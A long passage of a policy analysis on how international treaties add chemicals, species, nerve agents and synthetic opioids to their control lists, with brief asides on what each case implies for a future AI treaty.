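Amendments to the Rotterdam Convention's main text are easier to adopt than amendments to its list. Three-fourths of the parties present and voting can adopt a change to the text, though states must then ratify it. Supporters of listing have tried to use this route to change the voting rule.

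In October 2016, twelve African states proposed amending Article 22 of the Rotterdam Convention so that three-fourths of the parties could list a chemical when consensus failed. They withdrew the proposal in 2019. Zimbabwe, one of the countries that objected to listing chrysotile, did not sponsor it, though the convention's *Proposed amendments* lists Zimbabwe as a sponsor of a second African proposal from the same day, on technical assistance.

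Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a more cautious plan, which had 14 sponsors by 2023, although Mali had withdrawn. It would have created a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference could not agree to put in Annex III. *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention*, by Australia's Asbestos Safety and Eradication Agency, gives chrysotile as an example. According to the sponsors' brochure on the Rotterdam Convention (2023), the change would have taken effect only after three-fourths of the parties ratified it. The parties that had ratified it could then have listed a chemical by a three-fourths vote, and the new duties would have applied only to them.

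Opponents said two lists would be confusing to run and questioned whether the plan was legal. China argued that the proposal in effect amended Annex III and so needed consensus. On the last day of the 2023 conference, Nigeria called for a vote. Russia twice challenged the president's decision to hold one and lost both times. The amendment needed 99 votes, but only 92 of the 132 parties present and voting supported it in the secret ballot, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023).

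At the 2025 conference Kazakhstan proposed a rule with the opposite effect. It would have allowed any item to be dropped from the agenda if members had not settled it after three ordinary meetings, and chrysotile had been on the agenda for nine. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. Eight chemicals that the committee has recommended, including mercury and chlorpyrifos, are now waiting for the next conference.

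### Does consensus keep states in and complying?

Defenders of consensus argue that states stay in a treaty when nobody can impose duties on them, and that they carry out what they have freely accepted. China told the 2023 conference that making the minority subject to the majority harms all parties. Export control groups also work by consensus. Their members enforce the lists through national laws, so if the groups decided by majority vote, an outvoted government could decline to enforce a listing.

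The ozone treaties are evidence against the claim that majority rule drives states away. Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol and none has left, even though an adjustment can bind a state against its will. The United Nations (2018) expects the ozone layer to recover around mid-century. But members appear never to have put an adjustment to a vote, so the Protocol does not show how a government behaves after losing one. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a state that expects to lose has a reason to bargain for extra time or money instead of refusing. Conditions were also unusually good, because substitutes for CFCs became available quickly, the fund paid for developing countries to adopt them, and the Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

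Compliance was less smooth than membership. In 1995, Russia told the other parties that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, which the parties had set by adjustment. Russia had joined the consensus on that deadline but still missed it, so consent did not guarantee compliance. It stayed in the treaty and ended CFC production in late 2000, with foreign funding.

The Rotterdam Convention has kept Russia, Kazakhstan and India as members, as the argument for consensus predicts. But because chrysotile is not listed, their membership does not protect importing countries from unwanted shipments of it. The argument for consensus is strongest where a rule depends on the objector's cooperation, as this one does, because exporting governments have to stop the shipments. Outvoting Russia might achieve little if it then ignored the listing. Annex VIII avoided that problem by binding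 only the states that ratified it, yet 40 parties still voted against it. Some had legal objections, but a wish to avoid new duties cannot explain the opposition, since parties could have avoided those duties by not ratifying.

Parties have sometimes reached consensus after years of disagreement. In 2025 the conference listed carbosulfan, which members had blocked at four earlier meetings, and a formulation of fenthion, a pesticide used against crop-eating birds, which had been on the agenda for ten years. Every party supported both listings. One observer suggested that help with other ways of controlling the birds had changed minds on fenthion. Canada changed its position on asbestos after its mines closed, but the treaty did not cause the closures. Ten conferences have not been enough to persuade a producer with a working asbestos industry.

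After the 2023 vote, India pointed out that the 40 opponents represented more than half of the world's population. A count of states can hide who will bear the burden, which is why the Montreal Protocol's original rule required a share of consumption as well as a number of votes. An AI treaty would have the same problem, because a few countries host most of the leading developers. If votes were weighted by computing power, decisions would be more likely to have the support of the states that must carry them out, but those states could also block controls aimed at them.

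## How CITES puts species on its appendices

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, or CITES, gives experts less power than the chemical treaties do. Any member state can bring a species to a vote, whatever scientists think, and two-thirds of the states voting can add it to the appendices. A species can go from proposal to control in about eight months, while the pesticide chlorpyrifos took more than five years under a chemical treaty. But nobody has to establish beforehand whether a CITES listing will help the species.

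### What each appendix requires

CITES controls trade across borders and leaves hunting and domestic sales to national law. Its three lists, called appendices, carry different duties:

| Appendix | Species it covers | What trade requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect | An export permit and an import permit, and the import must not be mainly commercial |
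| II | Those that could become threatened without trade controls, and others that need control to make those controls work | An export permit |
| III | Those that one country protects and wants help with | An export permit from that country, or a certificate of origin from any other |

Before a country exports anything in Appendix I or II, its scientific authority must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. An Appendix II listing therefore creates both a procedural duty to issue permits and keep records and a substantive duty to refuse harmful exports. Moving a species from Appendix II to Appendix I, known as uplisting, ends most commercial trade in wild specimens. Animals bred in captivity for sale are an exception, because the treaty treats them as if they were in Appendix II.

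Nearly 1,100 species are in Appendix I and about 37,000 in Appendix II, according to Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*. A country can add its own species to Appendix III without a vote. The *CITES Amendment Proposal Checklist* suggests doing this to collect trade data when a government lacks the evidence for a full proposal.

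### From proposal to listing

The conference meets about every three years. Article XV of CITES (1973) requires members to submit proposals at least 150 days before the meeting. The secretariat must then consult the other members and interested bodies, and circulate their responses at least 30 days before the meeting. Proposals usually come from countries where the species lives. Some of these governments lack the expertise to write one, so conservation groups help them, or draft a proposal themselves and look for a government willing to submit it.

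The criteria are in CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, which members first adopted in Fort Lauderdale in 1994. For Appendix I, the biological criteria concern small populations, restricted ranges and marked declines, and there must also be evidence that trade affects or may affect the species. A species qualifies for Appendix II if it needs trade controls to keep it from meeting the Appendix I criteria. It can also qualify if it looks so much like a listed species that customs officers may be unable to tell them apart. Members can list whole groups at once, as they did with about 28,000 orchid species. The resolution also calls for precaution when the evidence is uncertain.

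Members get advice from several bodies before they vote. The secretariat publishes a provisional assessment of each proposal, as it did in CITES's *CoP16 Doc. 77* for the 2013 conference. Two conservation organisations, IUCN and TRAFFIC, send members a separate technical review of whether each proposal meets the criteria. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) advises on commercially fished species. CITES also has expert committees for animals and plants, and Switzerland usually submits a few proposals that they recommend, but no proposal needs the committees' approval. The criteria are in a non-binding resolution, so members can adopt a proposal that doesn't meet them. The Stockholm Convention's screening test, by contrast, is part of the treaty.

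If members cannot reach consensus, they vote, and a listing needs a two-thirds majority to pass. It takes effect after 90 days unless members agree to a delay. Within those 90 days, a state can opt out by entering a reservation. Other members then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species, but they can still trade with it if its paperwork is comparable to what the treaty requires.

### The eel vote in Samarkand

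CITES members met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025. They adopted 38 of 51 proposals and added 78 species to the treaty, as conservation scientist Daniel Challender reports in the Oxford Martin School's *How to regulate wildlife trade*. They rejected a proposal on eels.

CITES members agreed in 2007 to add the European eel to Appendix II, and IUCN classed it as critically endangered a year later, according to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025). The European Union, Panama and Honduras later proposed adding the rest of its genus, which has 17 species according to The Jakarta Post's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections* (2025). The EU argued that all the species look alike and that smugglers exploit this. Sustainable Eel Group's *Accelerating the Eel's recovery* records the complaint that traffickers mislabel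 European eels as unlisted species or mix the two.

Japan, which imports many of its eels, led the opposition. According to AgNavigator's *‘Not supported by science’* (2025), its delegate said that both the FAO and the secretariat had found that Japanese and American eels did not meet the population decline criterion. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't answer the EU's main argument, because a species can qualify as a look-alike without being in decline. A better reply was that rapid identification tests now exist, so officials may not need to control every eel species to protect one. Opponents also raised enforcement problems and the effect on livelihoods, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 27 November 2025* (2025) records.

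Japan asked for a secret ballot. The proposal got 35 votes in favour and 100 against, with eight abstentions. The EU casts one vote for each of its 27 member states, so probably very few other countries supported the proposal.

A review committee on the Stockholm model would have had to decide whether the look-alike criterion applied and give its reasons, though given the margin this would probably not have changed the result. Such a committee also cannot make members accept a change they dislike. At the same conference, members rejected a proposal to relax the controls on the peregrine falcon, in a vote of 74 to 61 with seven abstentions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that BirdLife International, a bird conservation network, had told members that current data still suggested the falcon was of least concern globally. The lack of a committee matters most when two-thirds of members want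 to list something that the experts would have stopped.

It also matters because nobody is required, at any stage, to consider what a listing will do. At the Samarkand meeting, members accepted Brazil's proposal to ban commercial trade in wild great-billed seed-finches, which are South American songbirds. Captive-breeding organisations had warned that the ban might increase pressure on wild birds. They had an interest in the outcome, since thousands of breeders would now have to register under CITES, but Challender finds the warning plausible. He points out that registering 37,000 breeding operations will take time, and that until then birds for the market will most likely come from the wild.

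*Think Before You Act* argues that this is a general fault in the treaty, because the criteria cover a species' biology and trade but not the consequences of listing it. The Stockholm committee examines the consequences of restricting a chemical in its Annex F review, which is one reason its procedure takes so long.

### Trade before a ban begins

Even the faster procedure gives traders at least 240 days of notice, 150 before a conference and 90 after it. The notice is longer if a state submits its proposal early.

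In a 2007 *Nature* article, Philippe Rivalan and colleagues examined legal import volumes for species that members were moving into Appendix I, during the 240 to 420 days between the proposal and the ban. *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007), a notice in The Student Zone, reports that they found the move was associated with a spike in trade. Traders had time to acquire more specimens or clear their stocks. The researchers said that further field work would have to establish whether these spikes harmed wild populations.

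Susan Mainka of IUCN disagreed that delays always have this effect. In ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, she pointed out that many elephant proposals since 1989 had not produced similar responses in illicit trade. This is useful evidence about elephants, but it doesn't contradict the *Nature* study's main finding, because that study measured legal trade.

I find another objection more troubling. Governments tend to propose bans when trade is growing, so imports might have kept rising even if traders had known nothing about the proposal. *International wildlife trade quotas are characterized by high compliance and coverage* found a similar pattern across 69 series of national quotas, with trade rising steadily until the year the quota began and then levelling off. The pattern alone can't show whether traders were rushing to beat the quota or governments were reacting to growing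 trade.

Announcing a future control gives people a reason to act before it starts, and CITES strengthens that reason. Specimens acquired before a species was first listed can still cross borders with a certificate proving it. A trader who imports animals before an Appendix I ban can also keep selling them at home if national law allows it. If the eel proposal had passed, its 18-month delay would have given traders a long time to build up stocks.

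Rivalan wanted CITES to speed up listing and act before a species needs a ban. An interim control starting on the day of the proposal would remove most of the opportunity to stockpile. But it would restrict trade in species that members then decline to list, and any one government could trigger it by submitting a proposal.

An AI developer that expected controls on some type of model would have a similar reason to finish training early, or to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model. Releasing weights is harder to undo than stockpiling skins, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them.

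### Which species the appendices miss

When governments choose which species to propose, they may overlook some that need protection. Challender and colleagues tested this with the Red List, IUCN's inventory of extinction risk. Among the 38,245 species the list classed as threatened or near threatened, they used its threat codes and descriptions to identify 2,211 that international trade was likely to endanger. CITES covered 1,307 of these, or 59%, and did not cover the other 904.

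Of the species CITES missed, 370 were endangered or critically endangered. Fish, including sharks and their relatives, made up about 35% of all the missed species, and many of the rest were plants, including tropical timber trees. Challender and colleagues attribute these omissions to the way proposals arise, since governments and campaign groups are more willing to champion well-known animals.

The size of the gap is uncertain because many Red List entries contain too little information about trade to classify the species. If trade threatens all of those species too, the total rises from 2,211 to 8,796. But the study used data from 2020, and members have since listed many of the sharks it identified. Challender and colleagues think CITES does "moderately well", considering that nobody had given it a usable list of species at risk from trade.

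Under one proposed process, a program would screen each update of the Red List and pass likely candidates to the treaty's scientific committees, which would check them against the criteria and recommend listing proposals. In 2022 members asked those committees to consider ways of supplying such information. The proposed process would leave the vote as it is but make the choice of candidates depend less on which governments take an interest. It would also give the committees more work.

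### Whether listing helps wild populations

The broadest recent evidence is fairly encouraging. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2023), in *International environmental agreements and imperfect enforcement*, combined population records for more than 3,000 vertebrate species from 1950 to 2015 with the dates when CITES members listed them. Listed species are often in worse trouble to begin with, so simply comparing them with unlisted species would be misleading. The study therefore used repeated counts over time to control for fixed differences between species.

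In countries with strong enforcement, populations were about 22% larger 16 to 20 years after listing, and about 66% larger after more than 20 years. Appendix I and Appendix II had similar effects, so the choice between a ban and a permit system seems to matter less than enforcement. In countries with weak enforcement, listing had little effect except on large animals, perhaps because customs officers can recognise a rhino horn more easily than a rare lizard. Because populations take so long to respond, delays in listing are also harmful. Heid and Márquez-Ramos cite a finding that species wait more than ten years on average to be listed after scientists identify the threat from trade.

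"Strong enforcement" here means that a country's laws meet the treaty's four basic requirements, such as penalising illegal trade, not that the country catches many smugglers. The study controls for national changes such as habitat loss and armed conflict, but a government that lists a species may also start patrolling its habitat or breeding it in captivity. Those measures may account for some of the 66%.

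Critics argue that bans can make matters worse by raising prices, and their main example is rhinos. Members put black and southern white rhinos in Appendix I in 1977, and *An analysis of threats, strategies, and opportunities for African rhinoceros conservation* argues that the listings sharply raised the black-market price of horn and so encouraged poaching. The *Nature* paper reported that horn prices in South Korea rose by 400% in the two years after the ban. Commercial interest in rhinos also continued. *Early warning of trends in commercial wildlife trade* found 526 patents involving rhinos, all filed after 1977, most for products containing horn.

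Defenders of bans can point out that the rhino ban stopped legal trade across borders but left domestic markets open. According to the *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures*, black rhino numbers across Africa began to recover only after four Asian consumer countries agreed in 1993, under pressure from the United States, to outlaw those markets. But poaching surged again from 2007 with both international and domestic trade banned, and southern white rhinos had been recovering since the 1960s with some legal trade in live animals and hunting trophies. The 1989 ivory ban supports the case for bans better. The review reports wide agreement that it suppressed important markets and slowed poaching at the time, though the later benefits were uneven.

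The price argument does not settle whether occasional legal sales would help. Heid and Márquez-Ramos cite a study that found more elephant poaching after CITES allowed a one-off sale of ivory. Pincus (2025), in *Wildlife and Conflict*, found that such sales reduced armed conflict in elephant habitat by 23%, apparently by lowering the price. Cheaper ivory ought to discourage both poaching and conflict, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

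Pincus also found that CITES restrictions in general raised the likelihood of armed conflict in the affected species' habitat by about 40%. Prices in China rose after restrictions began, and armed groups could profit from the trade. In Africa, satellite data showed that felling of listed trees decreased in countries with strong institutions and increased in those with weak ones. Some of what Pincus calls bans are Appendix II listings, including the 2016 rosewood listing, so a permit system may be enough to push logging across a border. Total felling still decreased, so the listings did protect trees, but they also harmed people in the countries least able to enforce them.

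## How Novichok nerve agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons whether or not they appear on its lists, which are called schedules. By contrast, CITES requires permits only for species its members have listed, and the Stockholm Convention's bans cover a pesticide only if it is in the annexes. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not changed the schedules for more than twenty years when, in 2018, a nerve agent that was on none of them killed a woman in England.

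### The ban and the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its action on life processes. Under the general purpose criterion, such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules and is lawful in a waterworks, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a town.

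Inspectors cannot see intentions, and too many factories handle toxic chemicals to check them all, so inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look first. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses on a large scale.

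The treaty's strictest duties apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A government must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, about facilities that work with these chemicals, declare each year's planned activities in advance, and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from these requirements. No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

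### The procedure in Article XV

Changing the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard. Article XV requires a majority of all members to vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Under paragraph 4, changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure, set out in paragraph 5. The table shows how the first successful proposal went through this procedure.

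| Step | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A member state submits a proposal | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The OPCW's Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council recommends for or against | 90 days from receipt | In favour, 14 January 2019 |
| Any member may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
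| After an objection, the conference of the parties decides | Its next session | Adopted on 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after the Director-General's notification | 7 June 2020 |

The Executive Council has 41 member states. Its recommendation becomes final without a vote of the full membership if no party to the convention objects. If a party objects, the matter goes to the conference of all parties, which can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. One state can therefore delay an entry but, unlike under the Rotterdam Convention, cannot veto it. A change binds every party without ratification, and no party can opt out.

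The treaty has guidelines for what belongs in each schedule, but no review committee has to approve a nomination. Instead, the Director-General evaluates it, and a Scientific Advisory Board of outside experts can advise him.

### Why the agents stayed off the schedules

Novichok is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a scientist in the programme, drew attention to them in the early 1990s. The Russian investigative outlet Proekt reports that security officers came for him in the autumn of 1992 and that the state tried him in 1993 for disclosing secrets. The trial is hard to reconcile with the Russian Foreign Ministry's statements in 2018 that Novichok did not exist.

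Western governments also knew about the agents by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments did not try to list them because a proposal might have exposed intelligence sources and methods, and because publicising a new class of nerve agents might have helped others to make them. Control lists are public, so a would-be weapon maker can learn from them what is worth investigating.

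The second reason still had some force after descriptions of the chemistry appeared in print, because the published accounts contradicted one another and readers could have used an official entry to decide which to believe. According to Russia's Defence Ministry, as reported by TASS, a 1995 American report made the name Novichok widely known but contained no data, and books published in 2007 and 2008 later gave formulas.

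That confusion was also an obstacle to listing. Kelle reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, published in 2022 by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that the Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011. The board had no information that could confirm the books' claims. Any government that had better data apparently did not share it.

Secrecy also made it harder to respond to an attack. According to Kelle, the OPCW searched the open literature in 2018 and found no verifiable data on medical treatment, protective equipment or detection. The OPCW has since added some of the agents to the database that laboratories use to identify samples, and researchers have published work on decontamination and emergency care. Secrecy may have slowed other would-be producers, but it could do nothing about a state that already had the agents.

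An AI control list would raise the same worry if it named a training method that gives models a dangerous ability, because the entry would confirm that the method works. Keeping the list secret would avoid this, but developers would not know which methods it covered.

### From Salisbury to the vote

On 4 March 2018, an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June, two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same nerve agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

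The general purpose criterion already made the attack a breach of the treaty. Listing the agent would also require governments to declare any work with it. Guatemala raised the idea at an Executive Council meeting in April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. Kelle notes that these early calls did not account for the rule that only a member state can submit a proposal.

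The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so jointly on 16 October. They proposed two families of Novichok agents, one of which reportedly includes the Salisbury agent. On 30 November Russia submitted a counter-proposal with five parts:

- Two parts were much narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal.
- One was a single Novichok compound that the joint proposal did not cover.
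- One contained carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons.
- The last was a group of chemicals that some books had described as Novichoks.

The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) found that both families met the treaty's criteria. The Director-General's evaluation of the Russian package found that its last group did not meet them. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that, according to Canada's deputy representative, Russia refused to remove that group. The Council voted the package down on 25 February, and Russia called the rejection political.

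Five days before the 90-day period ended, Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. These objections sent both proposals to the conference. Russia wanted to merge them into a compromise text, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the disputed group.

After that, no delegation asked to speak. CBW Events's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a report from the conference, says members adopted both proposals by consensus with one fall of the gavel, and spontaneous applause followed. The wording of the decision may have helped members reach consensus. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) mentions Salisbury and the death in Amesbury but doesn't use the word Novichok or name Russia, even as the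 state that objected.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 according to Costanzi and Koblentz, or 20 June according to Kelle. Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objection delayed it by roughly eight months. The delay also gave Russia time to save most of its own package. If Russia had held out, the conference could probably have outvoted it, which may be one reason Russia compromised.

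### Chemical families and a single compound

Schedule 1 gained four entries. Two are the families from the joint proposal, which absorbed Russia's narrower versions. These entries are generic definitions, which cover every chemical that fits a description, including ones nobody has made yet. Kelle estimates that they cover about 300 billion theoretical structures, even before counting some types of variation. Russia's versions would have covered seven. The other two entries, both from Russia's proposal, cover a single compound and two families of carbamates.

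Russia complained that the broad families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. That seems likely for so large a class, but including them does little practical harm because the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents. Generic definitions are harder to write for drugs, because a dangerous substance may be chemically similar to ones that doctors prescribe.

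The broad entries also reduced the publicity problem a little. The joint proposal had to give an example from each family, and Kelle found that neither example had previously appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. The text therefore covers the Salisbury agent without singling it out, though diplomats partly undid this by saying publicly that the agent belonged to one of the families.

Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the change but identified several gaps. Someone could make a close variant of the single listed compound and stay outside Schedule 1, so they recommended listing its whole family. They also pointed to another Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described, and to many carbamates that fit neither of the new descriptions. Some of these are allegedly as potent as VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents already on the list. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling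 Novichok Nerve Agents after the Skripal and Navalny Incidents* (2022) summarised the pair's later work, which called the steps so far "important, but incomplete" and recommended controlling the ingredients by family too.

Another gap concerns the past. Members do not have to declare facilities that they dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the programme had developed Novichoks. The stated reason was that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia never had to declare the site under the new entries. (An AI treaty that applied only to facilities still running on the day of listing would give developers a similar way out.)

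In August 2020, about ten weeks after the schedules changed, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was on none of the schedules. *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Arms Control Today, 2020) pointed out that the general purpose criterion prohibits using any toxic agent as a chemical weapon. The agent's absence from the schedules therefore gave the poisoners no legal defence.

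### Solved or only masked?

Kelle, who worked at the OPCW during the dispute, asks whether the amendment settled the treaty's deeper problems over compliance or "only temporarily masked" them. He calls the agreement a temporary island of cooperation, and most of his evidence suggests that it masked the problems. Members still disagreed about who had poisoned the Skripals when they agreed on what to list.

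The Navalny case followed the same course. Russia proposed that OPCW experts visit, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used Article IX, the treaty's clarification procedure, to put four specific points to Russia. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address those points. Members did not request a challenge inspection, which would have allowed the OPCW to inspect a site at short notice. Kelle doubts that one would have established who was responsible.

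The dispute resumed in February 2026, two years after Navalny died in a Russian prison. Five European countries said laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs, in samples from his body, Lawless reports in *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*. Russia rejected the accusation. Its OPCW representative also argued that such toxins fall under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons and "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW", according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026).

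The legal part of that argument is weak. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that a toxin is still a toxic chemical under Article II, so both treaties apply. But the schedules include few toxins, and the rest are outside the routine system of declarations and inspections. The accusing states must therefore rely on the treaty's special procedures, which members have been reluctant to use. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, noted in February that members had not yet opened a formal OPCW investigation. In March the Czech Republic (2026) told the Executive Council that it supported another request for clarification under Article IX.

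Blaming the listing procedure for this would be unfair, because a schedule can require a government to declare a laboratory but not to admit to a murder. The amendment gave inspectors more chemicals to look for, which Kelle accepts is useful.

### A general ban with a list for inspectors

The Novichok case is a good argument for putting a general ban in a treaty's main text and using the list mainly for inspection. A list will always miss something, and under this design an omission weakens monitoring without making the weapon lawful. Governments can also keep a dangerous entry off the list for a while, as they did in the 1990s, because the ban still applies. New technology strengthens the argument. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, found that AI tools could help the organisation anticipate threats that the schedules do not capture.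 The same tools could reduce the skill and time needed to design a toxic chemical.

But officials cannot enforce a general ban from its wording alone. Kelle points out that people who oversee trade and industry usually work from lists, and that even a family entry is hard to apply without training in chemistry. A ban based on purpose also requires members to agree on which purposes are lawful. The treaty permits some toxic chemicals for "law enforcement", a term that negotiators left ambiguous to reach agreement. At the 2019 conference, members were still debating whether police could spray chemicals that act on the brain.

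An AI treaty on this pattern would ban certain dangerous systems in its main text and use a control list to decide which developers must report and accept inspections. The hard part would be defining the banned systems. A government that fills a shell with nerve agent knows what it is for, but a developer may train a model for ordinary work and discover a dangerous ability afterwards. A ban based on intended purpose would miss that model, so the ban would have to refer to what a system can do or how much risk it creates. Members would also need an agreed way to test for this.

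## Fentanyl, nitazenes and the choice between naming substances and defining classes

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the UN drug treaties have no general ban behind their lists. A chemist who alters a listed molecule may therefore produce a drug that is just as dangerous but, for a while, lawful. Makers of synthetic opioids have done this repeatedly, and governments have drafted laws in several ways to stop them. An AI treaty would face a worse version of this problem, because a model is much easier to alter than a molecule.

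### How the UN schedules a drug

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers drugs with effects like those of opium, cocaine and cannabis. Governments added the Convention on Psychotropic Substances in 1971, after newer drugs such as amphetamines had spread. Either a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can nominate a substance under both treaties, while the experts under the Stockholm Convention have to wait for a government to nominate one.

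WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists, reviews how liable people are to abuse the substance, how much it harms them and whether medicine has a use for it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes. UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a brochure from the UN drugs office, sets out the rules:

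| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of the votes cast for or against | Two-thirds of all members, so 36 votes |
| Freedom to depart from WHO's advice | Can only accept or reject it | Can list, refuse or pick another schedule, but must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings |
| Date of effect | The day a state receives the notice | 180 days after the notice goes out |
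| Interim control | The Commission can order it | Each state must consider it |

In 2020, a decision on cannabis passed by a simple majority of 27 votes to 25. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) allows a partial opt-out. A state can give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a new substance, but it must still apply a minimum set.

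The procedure is fast once the experts meet. The committee reviewed two nitazenes (synthetic opioids) and a synthetic cannabinoid in October 2025, and the Commission voted to list all three in March 2026. The opioid listings took effect on 29 May and the cannabinoid listing on 25 November, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

Most of the delay comes before the review, while evidence accumulates. Laboratories first reported the two opioids in 2021 and 2023, and the cannabinoid in 2015. UNODC (2026) estimates that the average new drug lasts less than two years in a national market, and many therefore disappear before anyone could list them. But waiting is sometimes reasonable. Laboratories detected the cannabinoid only five times in 2023, then 18 times in 2024.

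Interim control could shorten the wait. *CND Intersessional* (CND Blog, 2024) reports that one speaker at a Commission discussion in November 2024 called international scheduling reactive and suggested exploring the treaties' provisional measures, but noted that the texts contain few details on how to apply them. National governments can move faster, and Indonesia's representative said that its health ministry can often add a substance within a month.

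### How opioid makers stayed ahead of the lists

By August 2026, UNODC had counted 1,525 new psychoactive substances worldwide, including 110 that countries reported for the first time in 2025/6. The EU's drugs agency recorded 50 first-time reports in 2025 and was monitoring 1,050 substances (EUDA, 2026). The Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed three substances at its latest session. Many new substances never harm many people, so this comparison makes the procedure look worse than it is, but listing three a year is not enough to contain a family of drugs whose makers keep producing variants.

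Fentanyl is a medical painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Illicit producers made close relatives of it, called analogues, which had to go through the listing procedure one by one, a process American officials and researchers compared to whack-a-mole. By 2021 the schedules of the 1961 convention covered fentanyl and 26 named analogues, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

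China, then a main source of fentanyl-related substances, banned them as a class from 1 May 2019. Nitazenes appeared on the illicit market the same year. They were first developed in old painkiller research and are chemically unrelated to fentanyl, so the class ban did not cover them. UNODC's *Nitazenes* reports that 35 have emerged since 2019. The Commission had listed ten of them by June 2025 (UNODC 2025), and the March 2026 decisions brought the total to twelve.

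China also began by naming nitazenes individually. It controlled certain ones in July 2024, as part of a batch of 46 substances, and banned the whole class a year later. Shan Yehua, an official at China's narcotics control office, told China Daily (2025) that people were abusing new substitutes despite the existing controls.

Another family, the orphines, then spread. The Colombo Plan, an intergovernmental body based in Sri Lanka, presents both the shift from fentanyls to nitazenes and the shift from nitazenes to orphines as direct results of the Chinese bans in *Emergence of orphine class of synthetic opioids*. The evidence is better for the second shift. CFSRE (2026), an American forensic laboratory, found that nitazenes became less common in its toxicology samples after July 2025 while orphines became more common. EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) calls the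 rise in orphines "likely linked" to the ban on nitazenes.

But the ban cannot have created the orphines, because CFSRE first detected cychlorphine, now the most commonly reported one, in mid-2024, a year earlier. Producers seem to have had the replacement ready, and the ban probably led them to make it their main product.

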